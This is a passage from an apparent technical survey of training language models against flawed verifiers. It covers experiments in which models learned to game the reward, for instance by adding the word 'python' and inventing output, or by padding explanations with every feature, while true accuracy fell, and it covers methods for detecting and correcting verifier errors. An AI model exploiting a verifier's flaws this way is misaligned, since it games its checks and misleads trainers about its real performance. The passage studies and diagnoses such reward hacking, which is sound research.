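In the second case the error share also grows, but acceptance rises fast enough for correctness to improve at first. If gradient flow continues from that starting point, reward keeps rising, but correctness peaks at about 0.23, when acceptance is about 0.80, and then falls to about 0.11 by the time acceptance reaches 0.99.

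As in the argument about identical records, swapping the labels changes neither the rewards nor the updates. The first and third cases therefore have the same reward curve, even though the model is getting worse in one and better in the other.

Here the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the error share grows whenever q is above one half. This means that whichever accepted answer is already more common becomes even more common. Lochab and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO, where the expected change in the log of the probability ratio between two accepted answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. They also trained a softmax policy with three accepted answers, and nearly all the probability ended up on the one that was most likely at the start. When the accepted answers started out equally likely, whichever one appeared more often in the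 early samples came to dominate.

Sampling makes it hard for an answer to recover once it has become rare. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and in the other groups it earns no reward. Lochab and colleagues describe this as a threshold below which an answer effectively stops receiving a training signal. A correct answer that falls below the threshold may stay there even though the verifier would accept it.

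### Random errors and other update rules

Random errors, by contrast, can slow learning without preventing it. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model a verifier that accepts every correct answer with one fixed probability and every wrong answer with another. As long as the first probability is higher, correctness in their model rises towards 1. If the gap between the two is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. When they added such errors while training a language model on Python tasks, accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the point where the two probabilities were equal, as their theory predicts.

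That guarantee does not hold for systematic errors. In the first softmax case, the verifier always accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer, and always rejects the other wrong answer. Its acceptance rate is therefore 100% for correct answers and 89% for wrong ones (0.8 out of 0.9). If the errors were random, this positive gap would lead correctness to rise. Here, however, the accepted wrong answer earns exactly as much reward as the correct one.

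The outcome also depends on the update rule. Rad and colleagues consider a rule that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving the answer probabilities away from their current values. For small steps, the probabilities of answers with equal rewards then grow by the same percentage, so accepted errors become more common and the error share doesn't fall. Starting from the first softmax case, with a suitable choice of time unit, correctness would rise at 0.01 and accepted errors at 0.08, and the error share would stay at 0.89. Correctness therefore falls in the softmax case because of the softmax parameterisation, and Moya and colleagues say explicitly that neural policies need not follow the same pattern.

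### Simulated training with many answers

Moya and colleagues then test the decomposition on a larger case, the earlier simulated problem with eight prompts and 16 answers in each of the three groups. The problem is a contextual bandit, in which the policy receives a prompt, picks one answer from a fixed list and immediately gets a reward. Each answer has four numerical features, which the policy weights using four parameters. All the prompts share these parameters, so an update for one prompt affects the others.

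Acceptance starts at 2/3 in every run, and the starting error share is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The features are the same throughout, so the leakage starts at −1 and the hack bias at 4q:

| Starting error share | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness as reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | rises |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | falls from the start |

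In the run that starts at 0.3, the leakage stayed near −1 while the hack bias increased, so the error share kept growing and eventually outweighed the gains from rising acceptance. For a while, the run seems to be improving even to someone who can see the true labels. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier reinforcement-learning experiments, where true reward first rose with the proxy and then collapsed.

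A second experiment changed only the rejected answers. With the starting error share fixed at 0.3, Moya and colleagues moved the average of one feature of the rejected answers, which changed the leakage:

- With a leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell.
- With a leakage of −1, it rose for longer before falling.
- With a leakage of −3, it rose throughout the plotted range.

On this feature, accepted errors average +1 and correct answers −1. The leakage is positive when the rejected answers average −1.5, which puts the correct answers between them and the accepted errors. The policy then moves away from the rejected answers, past the correct ones and towards the accepted errors. All three runs began with the same acceptance rate and error share, so knowing both numbers exactly would not have been enough to predict which run would go wrong.

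A small neural network that learned its own features produced the same three outcomes as the table when averaged over ten random starts. Moya and colleagues also saw reward rise and correctness fall in a small language model trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Where the results stop applying

Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 are exact only for gradient flow. In the bandit, finite-step updates at a learning rate of 0.4 differed from gradient flow by at most about 0.01 in acceptance, error share and correctness, and by less at lower rates. Those updates still used exact gradients. Real runs add sampling noise, optimisers that rescale each step, and often a penalty for drifting from the original model, and any of these can change the result.

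The propositions also assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed. If an engineer adds tests halfway through a run, the verifier may start rejecting some wrong answers it used to accept, which changes q without any update to the policy. Because the quantities are averages over prompts, correctness can rise overall while falling on particular prompts. False negatives matter less, because the decomposition still describes the accepted answers when the verifier rejects some correct ones.

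Both conditions describe only a single moment, which is their most important limitation. The scores change as the policy changes, so an error share that is growing now may shrink later, and the feedback loop in the hack bias does not guarantee runaway growth.

Shang and colleagues study gradient flow with a softmax policy on a single prompt. They prove that if the verifier's reward is wrong only for answers that the initial policy almost never gives, then for a limited period, training on that reward produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. For the result to cover a longer period, those answers must be rarer at the start, and their maximum allowed initial probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the period.

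Experiments with language models also suggest that the starting frequency of a wrong answer does not, by itself, reliably predict how fast it spreads. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the sampled answers exploited one. Some models that used a loophole more often before training took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt, and between repeats of the same set-up. These results are consistent with Proposition 3.2, where the error share is only one of the inputs, but they don't test the formula directly because Deng and colleagues tracked how often each behavior occurred and did not measure the gradients.

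## Training runs in which the truth was known

The formulas for the error share need true labels, which an ordinary training run lacks. A few research groups have therefore picked tasks where a program, called the oracle, can score every answer exactly. They trained a model against a deliberately worse verifier and logged both the reward, which any trainer sees, and the oracle's true score throughout the run. We can then ask whether someone who saw only the reward would have noticed anything wrong.

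### Sums with planted mistakes

Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and put one kind of mistake into the verifier in each run. Every step used 64 new sums, so the models could not improve by memorising answers. After training, each model tried each of 500 new sums 16 times. The percentage of attempts with the right answer, pass@1, estimates correctness, p_G.

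The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6%, and training with a perfect verifier raised this to 85.6%. Random errors barely changed the endpoint. With a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%, and with one that rejected half of all correct answers it reached 84.1%. (OLMo lost more in the second case, ending at 80.0% instead of 93.5%.)

Accepting wrong answers systematically did much more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the true value, Qwen ended at 69.2%. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", Qwen ended at 64.3%. When the accepted word was "python" instead, Qwen ended at 0.6%, far below where it started. OLMo scored 54.3%, 54.3% and 2.0% in the same three set-ups. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters.

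Ranking these runs by reward gives a very different order. With the verifier that tolerated near misses, the fraction of wrong answers that passed rose to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer was rewarded, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from. The two trigger words also let the model earn the reward without getting the sum right. A trainer would therefore have seen a reward near 1 in all three runs, higher than the clean run ever reached. If nearly all answers pass, the error share q is about 31% for near misses, 36% for "Certainly" and 99% for "python". A model that is right 84.1% of the time, however, gets an average reward of about 0.42 from a verifier that rejects half of its correct answers. Anyone choosing among the finished models by reward would have discarded this model, which is one of the best, and kept the "python" model, which is almost always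 wrong.

A reward that reaches its ceiling early may be a sign that the verifier is rewarding wrong answers. This sign is useful mainly when there is a clean run on the same task for comparison, because an easy task or a strong model also makes the reward reach its ceiling early.

The text of the answers also changed. With "Certainly", the model started its answers with the word and still did mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something like Python code and then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. A reader would notice both habits immediately, but would have to check the arithmetic to find out how much each one hurt accuracy.

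### Why one trigger stalls training and another wrecks it

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take the advantage that each answer would get from a perfect verifier and average it over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their groups. To test the idea, they trained about 60 models, each against a verifier that wrongly rewarded a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the range:

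| Rewarded phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correctness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to copy the prompt repeatedly without answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rare enough to fade as the model learned addition. Phrases associated with better answers spread even when they started out rare, and correctness then stalled below the clean level.

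A trainer can count how often a phrase occurs but cannot compute its conditional advantage, because that requires the oracle's labels. The verifier's initial error rate is a poor substitute. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerated range of near misses, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it. This lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to the errors all being in the same direction, which teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

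The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse. The Qwen run headed for collapse at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and the curves stayed close to those from the clean runs. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's advantage being too low. That explanation seems incomplete, since a wrong answer with the word would still have earned 0.5 on average, while a typical answer at the start earned about 0.2. Perhaps the models learned addition before the word became common.

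The same flaw can be harmless for a different model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the flaw, and its curve looked like the clean one.

Strange-looking answers are not reliably wrong. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which kept the language detector from classifying them as English. Both models still got better at the sums, but later than usual.

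When the oracle replaced the faulty verifier on every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, although the "python" run still collapsed unless the oracle was used on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger, because it learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A schedule like this should also help the trainer detect when the model has come to rely on a loophole, which the reward curve alone does not show, because reward will drop on the steps that use the oracle.

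### Explanations with an exact score

Much of what people want from a model, such as a good explanation, is harder to score than a sum. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built an oracle for one narrow kind of explanation. Their model has to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request, such as an intern's attempt to email personal data to a public web domain. The features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of past violations, can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check every combination.

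The oracle works with sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing those features fixes the decision, whatever values the others take, and it is minimal if dropping any feature would break this. A good explanation cites the features of a minimal set and no others. One explanation from late in a training run cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision P was 3/8, or 0.375. Taking its recall R to be 1, because it cited everything that mattered, its true score is the usual combination of the two:

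F₁ = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55

The full score also subtracts small penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. The ground truth here is a number between 0 and 1, so a flawed verifier gives too much or too little reward rather than wrongly accepting or rejecting an answer.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps and tested it on 96 requests under policies it had not trained on. The model scored 0.731 before training. Training on the exact score raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. They then degraded the verifier in seven ways and found four patterns.

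When a verifier could not detect padding, the model learned to exploit it by citing irrelevant features. One such verifier, the sufficiency proxy, rewards an explanation according to how fully the cited features determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so citing everything is a safe way to score well. After training, the model scored 0.940 on the test requests under this verifier, while its true score had fallen to 0.667. A verifier that measured only recall had the same weakness and gave the model 0.974 when its true score was 0.692.

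When the verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, the reward reached 1.000 almost immediately. All eight explanations in a group then earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score drifted to 0.714, within sampling error of its starting value. But when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on other software, one such run ended with a true score 0.094 below that of its comparison run, while its reward was still at the maximum.

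Random noise made the training less effective. The true score ended at 0.821, 0.678 and 0.641 when the verifier was wrong 5%, 15% and 30% of the time about whether the text cited each feature. The final reward in these runs was lower than the true score.

The remaining verifiers did little or no harm. One used an outdated policy that was missing a rule, and its two runs ended with rewards of 0.619 and 0.458 but true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. In another run, a language model read the explanations and listed the features they cited. The training reward reached 1.000 and the true score rose to 0.865. The first sufficiency run also ended with a training reward of 1.000, but its true score fell, so the final reward does not distinguish these two runs.

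The average number of features cited did reveal the padding. It rose in the sufficiency runs, from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, and fell in the runs with the exact score, from 5.3 to 3.9 and from 4.0 to 3.8. Counting features requires no labels. Counting words would not have revealed the padding, because explanations got shorter in the padded runs, as they did in most others.

Arunkumar and colleagues knew to count the cited features because they understood how the sufficiency proxy could fail, and they predicted the padding before the run. A trainer unaware of the flaw would have had no particular reason to watch that count among hundreds of other numbers. A rising count alone also does not prove padding, since some decisions do depend on many features. On 80 decisions from real published policies, the padding model cited nearly everything and got the highest average F₁ of any version,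 0.779, though the differences were within sampling error. The average therefore did not reveal the padding, even though each decision was scored exactly.

### Testing the verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is to predict the damage in advance. They wrote sets of explanations with known citations, including a faithful one, one padded with every feature, and one that only names the decision. They then took pairs with different true scores and recorded how often the verifier ranked the worse one higher, counting ties as half. This rate, which they call the selection error, is 0 for a verifier that ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 for one that picks at random.

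The verifier that checked only the decision scored 0.504, and the sufficiency proxy scored 0.208. The outdated policies scored between 0.023 and 0.042. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so a verifier that scores every answer too low but ranks them roughly correctly still moves the model in the right direction. This is why the model could improve in those runs even though the reward looked so bad.

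The language-model judge was a good test because its average scores and its selection error led to different predictions. Before training, it gave explanations an average score of 0.884, when their true average was 0.731, and this overscoring led Arunkumar and colleagues to expect hacking. But its selection error was only 0.090, which suggested that it would do little harm, and it did none that they could measure.

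They then fitted a formula to the damage, meaning how far a run's true score ends below that of the runs trained on the exact score:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error on the training policies, and u is the fraction of steps on which the rewards in a group differed. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives damage of 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. For the verifier that checked only the decision, the formula gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

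The close fit did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the trainer in different software and committed to their predictions beforehand. With the constants above, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the first sufficiency run, but the result was 0.084. Damage across ten replication runs ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested and ruled out three technical explanations, and the cause is still unknown. The direction of the effects replicated better than their size. Damage was positive in all ten runs and clearly distinguishable from zero in seven, the padding came back every time, and overrating was again worse than underrating, though by an uncertain margin. All the trained models were small, with at most about four billion parameters.

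The audit can indicate that a verifier is likely to be hacked, but not how badly. It also requires outside information about which of two explanations is better, since only u comes from the training record. For code, the equivalent would be a collection of programs already known to be right or wrong.

### Rising accuracy under random rewards

A trainer who distrusts the reward might watch accuracy on a standard benchmark instead, but that accuracy can rise even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with rewards decided by a coin toss. The average reward in such a run stays near 0.5 whatever the model does, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

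Another of their experiments is even closer to the problem of accepted errors. They selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only responses that gave that answer. Unless the answer key was mistaken, every accepted answer was an error, so q was 1. Accuracy still rose by 24.1 points.

These gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under the same rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models, training the specialised Qwen model on anything other than correct labels changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

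The model's existing habit of writing Python code partly explains this. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run it, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. Rewarding only the presence of the word "python" pushed the share above 99% within 20 steps and also raised accuracy. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, which involved the same word, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The answers changed similarly in both cases, with more of them containing code, even though accuracy rose in one and fell in the other.

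Researchers still disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can raise the probability of a token (a short piece of text). The limit is often 20% of the current probability, so a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. This favors whatever the model already tends to write. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

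Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and only correct rewards gave steady gains on them. They also found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's scores, so some of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of this line of research, arguing that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting.

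Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues saw a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoner improve from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable. They argue that random rewards harm strong models less. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the correct answers lose an expected n(G − n)/G in total advantage under random rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, that is 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14. The formula also gives 1.75 with 2 correct, so it cannot by itself explain why weak models fail to benefit. Chen and colleagues add that, once most answers are correct, a shrinking share of the loss comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones.

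Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two saved versions of one OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of a training phase with more maths in it. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained an average of 13.7 points on synthetic problems, while the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must therefore come from the model being trained. In another experiment they replaced the text of every question with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. The best of 32 runs still went from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run got above 23% when they removed it. They also report large differences between runs, which makes their results easier to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, who found training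 with random rewards too unstable to rely on.

Whichever account is right, a benchmark score measures the model and not the rewards. It can show that training did no obvious harm to the tested skill, but not that the accepted answers were correct. Some gains may need very little information. Egashira and colleagues raised an untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3% just by making its sampling less random.

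Trainers also often watch entropy, the randomness of a model's output. Chen and colleagues found that entropy does not track accuracy. Under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. On harder problems, entropy fell while accuracy stagnated.

### Visible and true curves compared

Verifiers with natural flaws produce similar pairs of curves, and Gupta and Joshi collect several examples. In one, training against a language-model judge that readily rewarded stock openings turned 94.26% of the outputs into the phrase "Thought Process:". Against another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on maths problems, mostly into empty answers. Reading a handful of outputs would have exposed either failure, but other errors are harder to spot in the outputs. Against a logic checker that tested only the predicted labels, reward and true score began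 to diverge around step 250, as models listed labels instead of finding the rule behind them. In another study, training against weak programming tests raised the reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on stricter tests.

The table compares the main runs. For the sums, the true score is Qwen's pass@1, and the reward under random rejection is calculated from that score.

| Run | Visible reward | True score | Visible warning |
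|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues: perfect verifier | Rises to about 0.86 | 20.6% to 85.6% | None needed |
| Egashira and colleagues: half of correct answers rejected at random | Ends near 0.42 | 20.6% to 84.1% | Low reward, but a good model; repeated checks give different verdicts |
| Egashira and colleagues: near misses accepted | Near 1 from about step 50 | 20.6% to 69.2% | Early ceiling |
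| Egashira and colleagues: "Certainly" accepted | Near 1 | 20.6% to 64.3% | Answers open with the same word |
| Egashira and colleagues: "python" accepted | Near 1 | 20.6% to 0.6% | Answers turn into code with invented output |
| Arunkumar and colleagues: sufficiency proxy, first run | Reaches 1.000 | 0.731 to 0.667 | Features cited rise from 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Arunkumar and colleagues: only the decision checked | 1.000 almost at once | 0.731 to 0.714 | 137 of 150 steps without a learning signal |
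| Arunkumar and colleagues: language-model judge | Reaches 1.000 | 0.731 to 0.865 | None needed |
| Arunkumar and colleagues: outdated policy, second run | Ends at 0.458 | 0.731 to 0.840 | Low reward, but a good model |
| Shao and colleagues: random rewards | Flat near 0.5 | 49.4% to 70.8% | Reward never improves; share of answers with code rises from 65% to 95.6% |

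## Estimating the verifier's error rates without an answer key

Two numbers summarise a verifier's mistakes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the fraction of correct answers that it rejects. Egashira and colleagues could set both rates because they had an oracle. A trainer without one sees only acceptance, which mixes the two rates with correctness:

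p = p_G·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p_G)·FPR

Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of answers and never rejects a correct one. All three rows below fit:

| Correctness, p_G | FPR | Error share, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

This is one equation with two unknowns. If the verifier can also reject correct answers, there are three unknowns, and the equation also holds if 75% of answers are correct, the FNR is 20% and the FPR is zero. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of p more precise but adds no equation. Adding equations requires extra verdicts on the same answers and an assumption about how the errors in those verdicts are related.

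Such an assumption can get around the impossibility proofs of Moya and colleagues by ruling out the rival correctness assignments, but it is hard to know whether the assumption is true.

### Checking the same answer many times

The most convenient assumption is that the verifier's errors are random and independent from one check to the next. If the FNR is 10% and the FPR is 20%, a correct answer submitted 20 times passes 18 times on average, and a wrong one passes 4 times. An engineer who labels an answer correct if it passes at least 11 times will mislabel about 1 in 1,800 wrong answers and fewer than 1 in 100,000 correct ones.

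The engineer can estimate the verifier's error rates from the pass counts. Over many answers, the counts form two clusters, one around 18 and one around 4. The positions of the clusters give the two error rates, and their sizes give the share of correct answers. In principle, three checks per answer are enough to estimate these three unknowns, because the shares of answers that pass 0, 1, 2 or 3 times add up to 1 and so give three independent equations. Labelling individual answers reliably takes more checks.

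This works only if the verifier is better than chance. A verifier that accepted 90% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones would produce the same two clusters, but the high cluster would contain the wrong answers. The sample must also contain both correct and wrong answers. A single cluster around 18 acceptances could mean that every answer is correct and the FNR is 10%, or that every answer is wrong and the FPR is 90%.

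The method fails completely when the verifier is deterministic, such as a fixed test suite. Every accepted answer, right or wrong, would pass all 20 times and the rest would never pass, so an engineer would conclude that the verifier never errs.

A model judge's verdict on the same answer can vary between samples. Asking the judge repeatedly averages out that variation but leaves its biases in place. If a judge accepts an empty answer 95% of the time, repeated checks will still group that answer with the correct ones.

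### Correcting the average update

Suppose now that the engineer has learned both rates from somewhere. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0.2. Training can only exploit the difference, which is called Youden's index:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Here J is 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that prefers wrong answers has a negative J. The equation for acceptance becomes p = FPR + J·p_G, so the engineer can solve for correctness:

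p_G = (p − FPR) / J

An acceptance rate of 0.60 then implies that about 57% of answers are correct. The probability that an answer is wrong but accepted is 0.20 × 0.43, or about 0.086, so about 14% of accepted answers are wrong. The engineer knows how many accepted answers are wrong but can't tell from these rates which ones they are.

The backward correction of Cai and colleagues applies the same rearrangement to each reward. It replaces R with (R − FPR)/J, which turns an acceptance into +1.14 and a rejection into −0.29. The averages come out right:

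- correct answers: 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1
- wrong answers: 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0

The expected update is therefore the one a perfect verifier would have produced. But every accepted answer still gets +1.14, including the wrong ones. The correction relies on wrong answers being rejected often enough for the penalties to cancel these undeserved rewards.

Dividing by J amplifies sampling noise when J is small, and the FPR is often hard to estimate. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose a forward correction, which needs only the FNR. It weights accepted answers by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, here +0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is then 0 for correct answers and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. Penalizing wrong answers has the same average effect as rewarding correct ones by the same amount, so the expected update points in the right direction and is J times the proper size.

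The backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds the same constant, and computing the advantages cancels both changes. The earlier group of eight with two acceptances would still have advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the corrected rewards in place of the advantages.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) instead presents two versions. One divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. The other uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide. Subtracting the mean removes the FPR from the formula, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J.

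That modest change strengthens the reward relative to the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, but it does not alter which answers in a group the update favors. It can still matter, because El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when the strength of the penalty is fixed, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles.

### Where the rates come from, and what the corrections gain

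The two groups get their rates from outside the training record. Cai and colleagues appeal a random sample of the answers that a rule checker rejects. The appeals go to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers that rules miss. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and the trainer appeals 40 of the 400 rejections. If TinyV overturns 15 of those 40 rejections, about 150 of the 400 rejected answers were correct, and the false negative rate is 150/(600 + 150), or 20%.

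The calculation counts all 600 accepted answers as correct. That is reasonable for rule-based maths checkers that almost never accept a wrong answer, but not for a weak test suite. Any mistakes TinyV makes also carry over into the estimate.

El Mansouri and colleagues build a labelled calibration set by setting aside 20% of the training problems with their correct solutions and making half of those solutions wrong, by changing numbers or, for code, inserting bugs. They then convert the scores of a reward model, a language model trained to score answers, into accept or reject decisions and count the mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this gives 747 correct and 747 incorrect solutions, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. One reward model had an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%, so its J was 0.59. A reward model for code had an FPR of 53% and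 an FNR of 23.3%, so its J was only 0.24.

The calibration set may understate the FPR, though, because the policy's own mistakes may look more plausible than a solution spoiled by altering a number.

The corrections help most when the errors are artificial and match the assumed model. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, so J was 0.1. The model reached 48.4% without the correction and 56.3% with it, compared with 74.3% under perfect rewards. At milder error rates of 10% and 20%, Llama-3.2-1B reached 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it, compared with 65.7% under perfect rewards. Removing noise cannot explain why the corrected model did better than the one trained without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser, but a simpler possibility is that the original setting gave the reward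 too little weight.

The gains are smaller with real verifiers. Cai and colleagues trained four models against a rule checker, and the forward correction raised their average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 41.1% to 43.1%. Simply restoring the reward to answers that TinyV approved was less effective, and three of the four models did worse with it than with the uncorrected checker. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, the Dr. GRPO version added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. On programming problems, it raised one model from 9.0% to 10.5% and another from 8.55% to 8.68%.

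Rough estimates of the error rates may be good enough. When Cai and colleagues deliberately set the assumed false negative rate 10 percentage points too high or too low, the forward correction performed almost as well. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the rates.

### Why systematic errors break the corrections

Both corrections assume that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. This is false for the earlier prompt with three answers, where the policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.1, the accepted wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the rejected one with probability 0.1. The FPR there is 0.89, the FNR is 0, and J is 0.11.

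With these exact rates, the backward correction turns an acceptance into a reward of (1 − 0.89)/0.11 = 1 and a rejection into −0.89/0.11 = −8. The corrected reward averages zero over wrong answers, as it should. But the accepted wrong answer gets +1 every time, just like the correct one, and the rejected answer gets the whole penalty of −8. The forward correction fails in the same way, since it gives both accepted answers a weight of 0 and the rejected one a weight of −1. The FPR also changes as the policy does, so an estimate from the start of training goes out of date.

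Cai and colleagues tested a departure from their assumptions, using a verifier that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Average accuracy was 20.3% for the untrained model, 17.6% after training without correction, and 31.9% after training with the forward correction. A hash of the problem and the response determined whether the verifier made a mistake, so the same response to a problem always got the same verdict. The corrections can therefore work even when rechecking a response would not reveal a mistake. However, the FPR was 20% for every format, so a wrong answer's format did not affect its chance of passing.

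One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested a harder case, in which the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. The verifier therefore consistently rewarded mistakes that the model was already inclined to make, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an error that the policy could learn to trigger, such as the "python" loophole that wrecked training on sums.

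### Reading J off the speed of learning

If a lower J slows learning, perhaps the speed of learning reveals J, with no need for labels. The theory of Rad and colleagues gives a formula for that speed. Write b for the probability of a wrong answer. Under random errors and GRPO,

ḃ = −η · (J/σ) · [b(1 − b)]² · C

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and C measures how concentrated the policy's answers are. A trainer knows η and can measure σ, but does not know b or C. If there are K kinds of correct answer and M kinds of wrong answer, C lies between 1/K + 1/M and 2. With five kinds of each, it ranges from 0.4 to 2, so two runs with the same J can differ fivefold in speed for this reason alone.

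The Python experiments of Rad and colleagues show how rough the inference would be even in favorable conditions. Each run trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,410 steps. The last column divides each run's gain by the gain with a perfect verifier, as someone might do to estimate J:

| True J | FPR | FNR | Final accuracy | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 8.0 | 1.00 |
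| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | 5.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | 0.6 | 0.08 |

The relative gain tracks J loosely, but the two runs with a J of 0.3 would give estimates of 0.40 and 0.23. The calculation also uses true accuracy and a comparison run with a perfect verifier, neither of which the trainer has.

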